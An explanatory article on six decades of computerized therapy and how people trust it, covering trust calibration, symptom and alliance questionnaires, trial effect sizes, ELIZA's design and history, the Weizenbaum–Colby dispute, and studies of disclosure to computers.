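# What six decades of computerized therapy teach about how people trust conversational AI

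## What is computerized therapy, and how is trust in it measured?

In computerized therapy, a program itself gives the user psychological help. The term doesn't cover software that only connects the user with a human therapist. It includes typed conversations with scripted programs from the 1960s, self-help courses on a computer, chatbot apps, and conversations about personal troubles with language models such as ChatGPT. Part of its appeal is that human therapy is hard to get. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) lists stigma, staff shortages and cost as barriers, and cites an estimate that at least 70% of people with mental illness worldwide go without treatment. It also cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion at least once.

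People who turn to these programs are often upset. Few can judge the quality of the help while they are getting it, but they still have to decide how much to trust it.

### Four generations of programs

- 1966: scripted conversation. ELIZA, a program by Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT, matched keywords in what the user typed and turned them into replies.
- From the 1980s: computerized cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT). Users work through a fixed course of lessons and exercises, with or without support from a person.
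- From 2017: rule-based chatbot apps. Apps such as Woebot offered CBT exercises as a chat on the phone, with replies that the designers had written in advance.
- From 2022: generative systems. Language models compose each reply afresh. Some products, such as Dartmouth College's Therabot, are therapy chatbots. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are not, though many people use them for emotional support. Companion apps such as Replika, sold as a friend or partner, now run on language models too.

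CBT is based on the idea that thoughts, feelings and actions affect one another. The client and therapist pick out a habitual thought ("everyone at work thinks I'm useless"), test it against the evidence, and agree on small changes in behavior to practice between sessions. The method is fairly easy to turn into software because it follows set steps, with worksheets and homework.

Rogerian therapy, named after the American psychologist Carl Rogers, has much less structure. The therapist offers warmth and acceptance, gives little or no advice, and reflects the client's own words back, on the theory that clients will then find their own way forward. ELIZA's best-known script imitated this style.

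A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a vast amount of text and uses them to produce new text piece by piece. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Volpato and colleagues note that users of rule-based chatbots repeatedly complained of rigid and generic replies. Language models largely fixed this problem, but unlike the designers of a rule-based app, their developers cannot read every sentence the program might send.

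### Confiding, bonding, believing and acting

A user may confide in a system, feel a bond with it, believe it competent, or act on its advice. Any of these can happen without the others, though writers on the subject often treat them as the same thing. A man may tell a program about his divorce at two in the morning, perhaps only because nobody he knows is awake, yet feel nothing for it and ignore its suggestions. A woman may miss a companion app badly when the company changes it and still think its advice poor. A student may follow a program's breathing exercise without having told it anything about herself.

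Survey data support measuring trust separately from use. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,343 people in seven countries who use language models for emotional support. They measured trust, perceived benefits and frequency of use separately. Among educated and higher-income users, those who trusted the systems more also used them more. Among older users and those of lower socioeconomic status, use was linked to practical benefits such as round-the-clock availability rather than to trust. The survey took place at a single point in time and relied on self-reported use, so it cannot establish causes, but it gives reason not to treat heavy use as a sign of trust. Volpato and colleagues' interviews and diaries from 24 frequent users support this, since all 24 named convenience as a reason for turning to AI.

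### Trust and reliance

The standard terms for trust in machines come from research on cockpits, ships and factories. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is behavior, meaning what the person then does with the system or its output. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

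Amat-Lefort and colleagues define trust differently, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and tie it to how safe the relationship feels rather than to what the system produces. A high score on their scale means that users feel safe with a chatbot, not necessarily that they think its advice is right. Many other questionnaires in this field are even harder to interpret. The same paper cites a systematic review of wellbeing chatbot studies in which more than half of the survey instruments came with no evidence that they measure what they are supposed to.

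People can trust a system more than its abilities warrant (over-trust) or less (distrust). Over-trust tends to lead to what Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called misuse, which is relying on automation too much. Distrust tends to lead to what they called disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

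Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with what the system can actually do. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 pieces of advice, and 60 are sound. Maya follows exactly those 60. Tom also follows 60 but picks them at random, so about 36 are sound and 24 are not. Ines follows all 100.

| User | Advice followed | Unsound advice followed | Sound advice ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 60 | 0 | 0 |
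| Tom | 60 | about 24 | about 24 |
| Ines | 100 | 40 | 0 |

Maya and Tom follow advice equally often, but only Maya's trust is calibrated. Ines over-trusts the chatbot. Tom's problem is harder to see because he follows 60% of the advice and 60% of it is sound, so his trust seems to fit on average. He misuses the chatbot about 24 times and disuses it about 24 times, and the two errors cancel out in the total. He lacks what Lee and See call resolution, the ability to tell higher competence from lower. He also lacks specificity, their term for trusting particular functions of a system, or trusting it at particular moments, rather than trusting it as a whole. A user with specific trust might take a chatbot's word on how to do a breathing exercise but not on whether to stop a medication.

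So researchers who record only how often people took a chatbot's advice cannot distinguish Maya from Tom. They also need to know which advice was sound. Finding that out for emotional advice usually takes a clinician's judgment or a follow-up some weeks later, and both cost money.

A trusting disposition is a separate matter. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. They suggest this may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

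Lee and See also sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). In emotional support, all three are hard for a user to assess. Results come late and have many causes, language models are opaque, and nobody designed a general-purpose assistant as a therapist. In the data of Amat-Lefort and colleagues, trust was associated with three qualities that a system can have while still giving bad advice: privacy, personalization and what they call humanlikeness, which combines perceived empathy with a human manner.

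### The alliance questionnaire

Psychotherapy researchers had a related concept, the therapeutic alliance, long before chatbots. The psychologist Edward Bordin described it as agreement on the goals of treatment, agreement on its tasks, and an emotional bond. In *An exploratory study of the working alliance*, Horvath (1981) turned this account into a questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory, for client and therapist to fill in after their third interview. In his small sample, the best single predictor of outcome appeared to be the client's score on tasks, meaning how relevant the activities of therapy seemed to the client. Horvath called for replication.

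The full inventory has 36 statements, 12 for each component, which people rate from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Totals run from 36 to 252, and a short form has 12 questions, according to the rehabilitation hospital Shirley Ryan AbilityLab. A higher score suggests a stronger alliance, but there is no agreed cutoff for a good one. CCMH's *Working Alliance Inventory* page, which introduces a six-item version to college counseling centers, advises clinicians to watch how scores change over time.

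Researchers who study software have had to reword the statements, and their versions differ. *The Association of Therapeutic Alliance With Long-Term Outcome* used a version for internet courses with human support. In that version, the bond items concern the psychologist who supports the user, and only the items on goals and tasks concern the program, so a high bond score does not measure attachment to a machine. The six-item digital version in *Engagement With Meditation Apps*, a 2026 survey, replaces "the therapist" with "the app", so people rate their connection with the software.

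The rewording can also make the questionnaire less reliable. In the meditation survey, the digital version as a whole had a good internal consistency of 0.85, out of a maximum of 1. The task items alone had a poor consistency of 0.40, meaning that people who agreed with one statement about tasks often did not agree with the other. "Agreement on tasks" may mean little when nobody has negotiated any tasks.

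### Two symptom scales

Trials of computerized therapy mostly measure results with short questionnaires that participants fill in themselves. On the PHQ-9, which measures depression, people rate how often nine symptoms have bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) set the thresholds at 5 for mild, 10 for moderate, 15 for moderately severe and 20 for severe depression. One item covers thoughts of death or self-harm, and some studies drop it and use the remaining eight as the PHQ-8.

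The GAD-7 does the same for anxiety, with seven items and a total score from 0 to 21. *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006) sets the thresholds for mild, moderate and severe anxiety at 5, 10 and 15.

Both teams checked their scales against telephone interviews by mental health professionals who had not seen the scores. A PHQ-9 score of 10 or more identified 88% of patients with major depression, and 88% of those without it scored below 10. The same threshold on the GAD-7 identified 89% of patients with generalized anxiety disorder, and 82% of those without it scored below 10.

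These figures make the questionnaires look better at diagnosis than they are, because most people who see a doctor have neither disorder. Only 29% of patients who scored 10 or more on the GAD-7 had generalized anxiety disorder. Even among those who scored 15 or more on the PHQ-9, only 51% had major depression. A trial that recruits people by questionnaire score therefore includes many who would not receive the diagnosis. The questionnaires measure severity better, though people who know they have had treatment may understate their symptoms afterwards.

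### Effect sizes and control groups

To compare trials that use different scales, researchers convert results into a standardized effect size. This is the difference between the treated and control groups' average scores at the end of the trial, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Hedges' *g* is a common version that corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.5 counts as moderate and 0.8 as large.

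An effect size of 0.3 means that about 62% of treated people end up better off than the average person in the control group, if scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. The figure would be 50% if treatment had no effect, so it does not mean that treatment helped 62% of people. PHQ-9 scores had a standard deviation of about 6 among the patients with major depression whom Kroenke and colleagues studied, so an effect of 0.3 is a modest difference of just under 2 points. The trial report *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth* cites 5 points as a suggested threshold for a clinically meaningful change. But that threshold applies to one person's change over time, and an average difference of 2 points between groups can include some people who improved by far more.

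The size of an effect also depends on what the control group received. People in a waitlist control get the treatment after the trial ends. Those in a care-as-usual group get whatever help is ordinarily available, and those in an active control get another plausible form of help, such as reading material or a mood diary. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 333 trials with 41,480 participants. Therapy had an effect of 0.95 in trials with a waitlist and 0.63 in trials with care as usual. If outcomes follow a bell curve, 83% of treated people did better than the average control in the waitlist trials, compared with 74% in the care-as-usual trials.

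The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the trials, and it seems to come from the control groups. People on waitlists improved by 0.37 from start to finish, and people in usual care by 0.64. Because even people on waitlists improve, a before-and-after comparison without a control group proves little. All of these trials involved some human support, so the exact figures may not apply to software that people use alone.

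One explanation is that people who are told to wait for treatment also wait to change. Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013), in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, tested this on 185 problem drinkers. Everyone received the same personalized feedback by post. The researchers told half of them that this was the treatment, and the other half that they were on a waiting list and would get the treatment in four weeks. At follow-up, 27.6% of the people who thought they had been treated were drinking within safe limits, compared with 13.6% of those who thought they were waiting. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and their three planned measures showed no overall difference. But among people who had already started to cut down, those who thought they were waiting had about six more drinks a week than those who thought they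 had been treated. These results are suggestive, but they come from one small trial about alcohol.

Active controls are the stricter test, because both groups get attention and a reason to expect improvement. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* summarizes an earlier review by Mohr and colleagues, which found that depression treatment had the smallest effects in trials with active controls. An effect of 0.3 against an active control can therefore be a better result for a program than 0.5 against a waitlist.

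## What did ELIZA show about trust in a machine?

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to pass for a lady by changing how she speaks. ELIZA could run many kinds of conversation, using a separate file, called a script, that listed the words to look for and the rules for answering them. DOCTOR was the Rogerian script, and most of what people say about ELIZA is about DOCTOR.

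The evidence that people trusted ELIZA consists of a few remarks by Weizenbaum and one short anecdote, though writers on chatbots often cite it as proof that people will trust a machine that understands nothing. Weizenbaum ran no trial and measured nothing, and DOCTOR gave users hardly any advice to follow. ELIZA is more useful for showing how a program can seem to understand, because a reader can trace each reply to the rule that produced it.

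### How DOCTOR turned a sentence into a reply

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained the method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". He asked readers to imagine a foreigner who catches only the words "you" and "me" but wants to appear interested. The program does much the same:

1. It scans the sentence from left to right for keywords, which the author of the script has listed in advance. Here the keyword is "you".
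2. It looks for a decomposition rule that fits. This is a template that cuts the sentence into parts. The rule (0 YOU 0 ME) stands for any number of words, then "you", then any number of words, then "me". It cuts the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. It applies a reassembly rule, which builds the reply. The rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) consists of fixed words and a slot for the third part, "hate".
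4. It prints "What makes you think I hate you".

The program has no information about hatred. If the user had typed "admire", the same two rules would have produced "What makes you think I admire you".

Ranking the keywords was one of a few refinements that made ELIZA's replies more convincing. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords, and a rule for "I" might produce the dull reply "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who talk about everybody usually have someone particular in mind, so the program replied "Who in particular are you thinking of". A user could easily credit the program with this insight, which Weizenbaum had written into the script beforehand.

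The program also rotated its replies so that it did not repeat itself too soon. When it found no keyword, it printed a stock remark such as "Please go on" or reused something the user had said earlier. Weizenbaum had programmed it to store some of the user's statements containing the word "my" for this purpose. In the conversation he published, a young woman mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types only "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program used the stored statement because it had no rule for "bullies", but the reply reads like a therapist making a connection.

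In his 1967 follow-up paper, *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum pointed out that all the other replies in that conversation respond only to the line just before them. Readers who find the conversation smooth have supplied the rest of the continuity themselves.

### Why Weizenbaum chose a psychiatrist

Weizenbaum needed a kind of conversation in which one party could seem to know almost nothing about the world. His example was a patient who tells a psychiatrist about going for a long boat ride. If the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum therefore did not have to store facts about boats or anything else.

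Weizenbaum wrote that the speaker supplies the assumption that there is a purpose behind a reply, and that this assumption may be wrong even when the listener is human. It helps speakers keep feeling heard and understood. They protect that feeling by crediting their partner with background knowledge, insight and the ability to reason.

This matters for trust because it hides errors. People adjust their trust in a system when they notice it fail, but a user who sees a therapist's purpose behind every reply has no reason to count an odd one as a failure. An irrelevant question can even look profound. Weizenbaum also described the limits of this generosity: a speaker who has to make too many excuses for a partner, or excuses that contradict one another, may decide that the partner was never so clever.

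### What people did with DOCTOR

According to Weizenbaum's 1967 paper, he told first-time users of DOCTOR to imagine a problem of the kind they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to step out of the role. When they did step out, the replies quickly got worse. So part of what looks like trust in these conversations was people following instructions.

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that the program was not human. He did not say how many, who they were or how long they had used it.

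The best-known observation is about Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and, he stressed, knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding.

We have little reason to doubt this story, since Weizenbaum was there and published it within a few years. Its meaning is much less certain, because we have no account from the secretary and no record of what she typed. She may have wanted to tell the program something personal, or she may have disliked having her boss read over her shoulder. Her request is evidence that she wanted privacy from Weizenbaum, but it doesn't show that she thought the program was competent or believed it understood her.

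*Weizenbaum's secretary*, a page on the history of the program, notes that later writers often confuse the secretary with the young woman in the published conversation. It leaves open whether the two were different people. Weizenbaum names neither in his accounts.

Weizenbaum's interpretation grew stronger with time. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which Korducki quotes in a History.com article, he wrote that very short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The "ELIZA effect" later became the name for the tendency to read far more understanding into a program's words than they warrant.

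"Delusional" is a strong word for the secretary, who by Weizenbaum's own account knew she was talking to a program. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) offers the more ordinary explanation that people constantly assign meaning to what they hear, usually from incomplete evidence, and could not hold a conversation otherwise. A program such as DOCTOR benefits from this habit. On this account, people need not be gullible or mentally disturbed to experience the illusion, and telling them that they are talking to a program may not remove it. Shrager's explanation fits the secretary better, though he has no experimental data from ELIZA's users to support it either.

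In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum proposed experiments in which subjects would believe that a person was typing the replies from another room. Researchers could then gradually make the program worse and see when subjects stopped believing this. He also wanted to know how much the opening instructions mattered, and what people come to believe about a machine when they know from the start that it is one. Shrager describes an outline among Weizenbaum's papers for a companion article on this subject. It starts with the observation that people can feel understood when their partner has understood only a fragment of what they said. As far as anyone knows, Weizenbaum never finished the article or ran the experiments.

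Psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital used ELIZA with a different script to study conversation between two parties, because the program kept one side of the exchange constant. They were not studying trust, but they noticed that plausible replies often started arguments about whether the computer was intelligent. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel looked more directly at how people made sense of a machine's replies, but never published the work.

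### What the archives have added

For more than fifty years, scholars knew ELIZA through Weizenbaum's articles and other people's copies. He had published the DOCTOR script but not the code for the program that ran it. In 2021, Shrager and an MIT archivist found a printout of that code among Weizenbaum's archived papers. *Reading ELIZA* (Marino and Berry, 2024) reports that it was only 411 lines long.

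The find made it possible to check the famous conversation. Lane, Hay and colleagues got the old code running in December 2024 on a simulation of the original computer, after writing a few missing functions and correcting a one-character error (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025). Given the published script and the young woman's lines, the program produced almost exactly the replies that Weizenbaum printed. It failed to match them in two places, both because the printout was of an earlier version that lacked one feature.

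The archive gives less reason to think the conversation was typical. Marino and Berry found copies of it with handwritten edits, and a second, much duller conversation that Weizenbaum had submitted with the article. They think he used the transcript to adjust the program until the dialogue had more resonance, and they do not suggest that he invented the famous conversation. The most widely reprinted evidence of ELIZA's power is therefore a good example that Weizenbaum selected and polished, and it doesn't show what most users' conversations were like.

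Memories of ELIZA need similar care, because many people who remember talking to it were using other programmers' versions or the many descendants of those versions, generally without Weizenbaum in the room or his instructions to play a patient. Soon after the 1966 paper came out, Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote a version in the language Lisp that spread through universities over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a hobbyist magazine printed Shrager's version in BASIC, which people could type into their home computers.

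Eight researchers have brought the archival work together in the book *Inventing ELIZA* (MIT Press, 2026). Killscreen's *James Gleick Reviews Inventing ELIZA in the New York Review* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive critical study of the program. In a post about the book, Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) argue that sixty years of copies have led people to mistake DOCTOR for ELIZA. They document at least five versions between 1965 and 1968, with scripts for psychiatric research, teaching mathematics and discussing poetry.

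Shrager goes further and argues that Weizenbaum never meant to build a chatbot. In Shrager's view, ELIZA was a platform for studying how people interpret machines, and DOCTOR was a demonstration that became unexpectedly popular. The 1966 paper's title, its list of proposed experiments and the unpublished outline all support this view. But Weizenbaum later told the historian Pamela McCorduck that he had meant to simulate, or caricature, a Rogerian therapist. He may well have had both aims.

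### From concealing misunderstanding to revealing it

In the discussion at the end of *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum observed that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output, and that they constantly had to judge whether to believe it. He wrote that ELIZA showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding", and so perhaps the illusion of judgment that deserves belief, and he saw "a certain danger" in this.

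Weizenbaum warned that people who felt understood by a machine might go on to believe what it said. His observations don't show that users did this, since DOCTOR made so few claims for them to believe, so he was right to say "perhaps". But he had identified a specific way in which trust could go wrong, and later researchers could test it.

Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that one of ELIZA's main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding, but that a program people could really communicate with would have to reveal it. His reason was largely practical. Users cannot correct a misunderstanding they do not know about, so a program that hides its errors never gets the information it needs to fix them.

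Weizenbaum wrote in his 1967 paper that the program had kept up its illusion "at the price of concealing its own misunderstandings". People do this too, sometimes out of politeness, but he thought it could not work as a universal strategy. In his view, the program's aim had to change from concealing misunderstanding to making it explicit.

He then demonstrated the change with a new version of ELIZA and a script for simple calculations. The user typed in formulas for the areas of a circle, a sphere and a square, entered 10 as the radius of a ball, and asked for the ball's area. The program had no information about the ball's shape. It printed that it could consistently assume the ball to be a circle, and asked whether to go on. The user typed "no". The program then proposed a sphere, the user typed "yes", and it gave the answer, about 1,257. Later the user stated that a globe was a sphere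 and asked for its area, and the program calculated the answer without asking for confirmation.

With the new script, the program also reported when it could not interpret what the user typed. The user had taught it a few German phrases and then mistyped one, and the program replied that it had not understood. The user corrected the phrase and got an answer. Weizenbaum gave another example, "Let me try to define what the call of the sea means". The sentence contains five of the script's keywords but fits none of its rules, so the program would again reply that it had not understood, whereas DOCTOR might have carried on as if it had.

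When nothing in a sentence matched, DOCTOR had printed "Please go on", which gave users no sign of the failure. The new script printed "I didn't understand you" instead, so users could learn which sentences it could handle. DOCTOR's users had little chance of developing what Lee and See later called resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between what a system can and can't do well.

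Edwin Taylor of MIT wrote a script for teaching physics that used a related technique. The student had to propose a way to synchronize clocks in New York and San Francisco. At one point the program summed up the student's plan, which involved two signals and a point halfway between the cities, and asked whether its understanding was correct.

These examples are very different from emotional support. A question about the area of a ball has a right answer, and the user can tell whether "sphere" is a sensible guess. A user who has just described a bereavement may find "I didn't understand you" hurtful, and may not be able to say what a correct understanding would be. The method also catches only failures the program can detect, so it misses cases where a rule fits the words but not the meaning. Weizenbaum never tested whether people trusted the new script more sensibly than they had trusted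 DOCTOR. Berry and colleagues have not found the source code of the later versions, so nobody can yet run that comparison on the original program. Still, current advice on how language models should describe their limits follows the same principle.

### The dispute with Kenneth Colby

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford who built computer models of neurosis, was at first an ally of Weizenbaum. Shrager notes that Weizenbaum thanked Colby in a 1963 paper for his "continuing and generous advice and support". The two later disagreed about what programs like ELIZA were for.

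In *A computer method of psychotherapy*, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) proposed using conversational programs to treat patients in hospitals that did not have enough therapists. In a passage that EMHIC Global reproduces, they wrote that a single computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour. They expected human therapists to help design and run the system, not to be replaced by it.

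Colby's case rests on the poor care patients were getting at the time. In a later paper he argued that it was dehumanizing to herd thousands of people into mental hospitals, and that computers might give them back some individual attention. *An investigation of computer-assisted cognitive-behavior therapy in the treatment of depression* (Selmi, Klein and colleagues, 1982) took up the argument, quoting a complaint that opponents of computer treatment often overlooked understaffed hospitals and clinics that did little but sort patients, frequently for treatments that were unavailable. If the realistic alternative is no treatment, a program can be much worse than a good therapist and still be worth having, and patients lose out when it isn't tried.

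In 1967 Weizenbaum's objections were mostly technical. He wrote that psychotherapy was not his field, that his work might conceivably lead to something therapeutic, and that unsolved problems in computing would delay Colby's plan for a very long time. By 1976 he had a moral objection, that people should not give computers certain tasks, including psychotherapy, even if computers can perform them. He believed that helping someone with an emotional problem requires being able to share in that person's experience of it, which a computer cannot do. He also held that treating people as less than whole persons dehumanizes them, and a program that processes their sentences without regard to their lives seemed to him to do that.

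Weizenbaum's claim is about what people owe one another, so better technology does not answer it. On his view, it would be wrong to offer a program even if it relieved depression as well as a therapist. Rejecting such programs also avoids a risk in Colby's argument: a hospital with a cheap program may stop trying to hire therapists, so that a stopgap becomes the standard of care.

In *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, Suchman (2026) defends a position close to Weizenbaum's and applies it to language models. She argues that people make themselves understood by working out meaning together in an open, shared world, and that no digital input can capture this ability. She wants to demystify computer systems and keep attention on the people and businesses responsible for their effects. Her argument is about what conversation is and does not predict whether a person who talks to a language model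 will feel less depressed a month later, so a trial that found such an improvement would not refute it.

Both men argued that the other side's arrangement dehumanized patients, but Colby compared the program with a crowded ward, while Weizenbaum compared it with the understanding that one person can give another. Trials can test Colby's claim that patients would be better off with a program, and his case is strong where they would otherwise get nothing. Weizenbaum's case is strongest where a program replaces a person.

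In 1966, however, Colby's program was not good enough to support his argument. It let people type whatever they liked and tried to respond as a therapist would, by questioning, clarifying, rephrasing and sometimes interpreting. Selmi and colleagues, citing the 1966 report by Colby's own team, write that almost everyone who used these programs felt annoyed or frustrated, because the computer often failed to answer pertinent questions. They give no numbers, but their source is the program's own developers, who had an incentive to report that people liked it.

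This result also undercuts the popular lesson from ELIZA. If simple programs so easily gave normal people the impression of being understood, Colby's users should have had it too. One likely reason for the difference is that Weizenbaum had asked his subjects to play a part and stay in it. People who bring their own questions and expect answers will run into a program's limits sooner, and Weizenbaum had predicted that the impression of understanding would then collapse.

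Selmi and colleagues concluded that computers were unlikely to deliver psychotherapy in its usual free-flowing form and would do better with structured treatments for particular problems. They wrote such a program, using cognitive behavioral therapy and mostly multiple-choice questions. Colby later produced a program for depression as well.

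## Why do people tell a computer what they withhold from a clinician?

While Kenneth Colby was trying to make a computer converse like a therapist, doctors at the University of Wisconsin used one for the simpler task of asking patients questions. Patients liked it, and some told it things they had not told their doctors. The most likely reason is that they felt less exposed when nobody was watching them answer. The effect is often small, though, and a paper form can produce much of it.

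### The Wisconsin interviews

Warner Slack and his colleagues ran their first interviews in 1965 on a small laboratory computer. The program displayed questions about allergies, the patient pressed one of four keys, and each answer determined what came next. *A Computer-Based Medical-History System* (Slack, Hicks and colleagues, 1966) compared the results for 50 patients with physicians' written histories. The computer did better on past illnesses but got less detail about current asthma. *Patient-Computer Dialogue*, a review Slack published in 2000, described the outcome more simply, saying that patients had given the computer more relevant information than they gave their doctors.

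This doesn't prove that the patients had been holding anything back, because a fact can also be missing from a doctor's notes if the doctor never asked about it or never wrote it down. John Greist, a psychiatrist who took up computer interviewing after seeing another intern do it in 1965, kept forgetting to ask patients important questions and changed his wording from one patient to the next, according to Psychiatric Times' *Physician Fills Niche With Self-Administered Psychotherapy Programs*. A program asks every question on its list, in the same words each time.

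Slack and Maultsby then built a psychiatric interview, which Spitzer and Endicott (1975) describe in *Computer Applications in Psychiatry*. The program had a cheerful manner, and when a patient answered "No" to a question about something bad, it might print "Gee, I am glad to hear that." A patient who wanted to please the interviewer might have found it harder to answer "Yes" to the next question. Even so, one summary the program printed for a physician lists three suicide gestures and feelings of guilt.

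Most patients enjoyed these interviews, but not all preferred them to a doctor. Slack reports that when his team asked for a comparison, the answers were mixed, and some people said they preferred the computer and also that they preferred the doctor, apparently to avoid hurting anyone's feelings. *Clinical Computer Applications in Mental Health* (Greist, Klein and colleagues, 1983) reports that patients often preferred the computer, particularly on sensitive subjects, and that most psychiatric patients gave it information at least as reliable as clinicians obtained. The exceptions were some patients with severe organic brain syndrome, florid mania or antisocial personality disorder. Both accounts come from people who built such programs and wanted doctors to adopt them.

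### Drinking and suicide risk

A fairer test is to have people and a computer ask the same patients for the same information. *Psychiatrists and a computer as interrogators of patients with alcohol-related illnesses* (1977) did this with 36 men on their first visits to an alcohol clinic. Two psychiatrists and a computer each interviewed every man on 72 points, such as his symptoms and how much he drank. The estimated error rates were all between 10% and 12%, so the computer was about as accurate overall as the psychiatrists.

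The men reported more drinking to the computer. The median was 1.58 kg of pure alcohol a week, or about seven bottles of whisky, compared with 1.19 kg, or about five bottles, in their answers to one of the psychiatrists. Nobody measured what the men actually drank, so the higher figure is more accurate only if they understated their drinking to the psychiatrists. That seems likely, since heavy drinkers have an obvious reason to do so.

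Slack cites similar results for impotence, attempted suicide and being fired from a job, though he notes that some studies found exceptions. His own group found that potential blood donors reported more HIV-related risk factors in a computer interview than in the questionnaire and interview the Red Cross was using.

In 1973 Greist's team reported that 22 suicidal patients interviewed by computer preferred it to talking to a physician. In a separate comparison, the team's program was better than experienced clinicians at identifying patients who went on to attempt suicide, and slightly worse at identifying those who did not. The numbers were small. Time's *A computer may know* mentions 72 cases comparing the program's predictions with therapists', and three patients the program correctly identified. Levine, Ancil and Roberts, in *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating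 Questionnaire*, later studied 102 patients hospitalized after harming themselves. Each had a computer interview and then saw a psychiatrist, and the computer predicted suicidality better than the psychiatrist did.

The programs could have predicted better than clinicians even if these patients had told the computer nothing they would withhold from a person. Greist and colleagues wrote that mathematical predictions had nearly always beaten clinicians' judgment, on diagnosis and treatment as well as prognosis. A formula weighs the same answers in the same way every time. Psychiatrists may not, and in Levine and colleagues' study the patient's personality affected how ill the clinician thought the patient was.

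### What changes when people think nobody is watching

Gratch, Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California wanted to separate the effect of being watched from everything else about computers. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), they used a virtual interviewer, an animated woman on a screen who asked questions aloud and responded with nods and smiles. They told some participants that she ran on artificial intelligence, and others that she was like a puppet and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. In each group, a hidden person actually controlled her for some participants and software controlled her for the rest.

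People who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and tried less hard to make a good impression. Who actually controlled the interviewer made no difference to either result. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* adds that people in the computer group disclosed more openly, and quotes the researchers' explanation that "no one is observing or judging".

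This is the best direct evidence that fear of judgment is the cause, because the interviewer looked and behaved much the same in both groups. Its one serious weakness is that the researchers analyzed only 154 of the 239 people they recruited. They dropped 21 sessions because the hidden operator had found out what the participant believed, and nine because the software failed. Most of the other people excluded seem to have given the wrong answer when asked afterwards who had been in control. Those who remained had accepted what the researchers told them, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

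People seem to fear the moment of telling more than being found out later. Gratch and colleagues describe an older survey method in which the interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent seals a written answer in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know someone will open the envelope. Some of Slack's patients likewise wanted their doctor to know about a problem but found it easier to tell the computer, which would pass it on.

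Confiding may also do people good, and a 2018 experiment by Ho, Hancock and Miner tested whether it matters who is listening. The team randomly assigned people to discuss either their feelings about a concern or only the facts. Participants believed their partner was either a chatbot or a person, and sharing feelings had equivalent effects in both cases, Ho explains in *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, published in Public Health Post. The supposed chatbot should have done better if confiding helps because the listener doesn't judge, and worse if a human listener's understanding is essential. Perhaps neither matters much, the two effects cancel out, or a single experiment may have missed a modest difference.

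### Is it the computer or the privacy?

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, appear to conflict on whether computers make people more honest. Gratch and colleagues cite one by Weisband and Kiesler in which people disclosed more to computers than in traditional assessments, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatized behavior. But *Meta-analysis in a digitalized world* lists two later ones, by Dodou and de Winter and by Gnambs and Kaspar, that found no difference in how far people slanted their answers to look good. *The Influence of Social Desirability on Sexual Behavior Surveys* likewise reports that some early studies found computers reduced this bias, while more recent meta-analyses did not.

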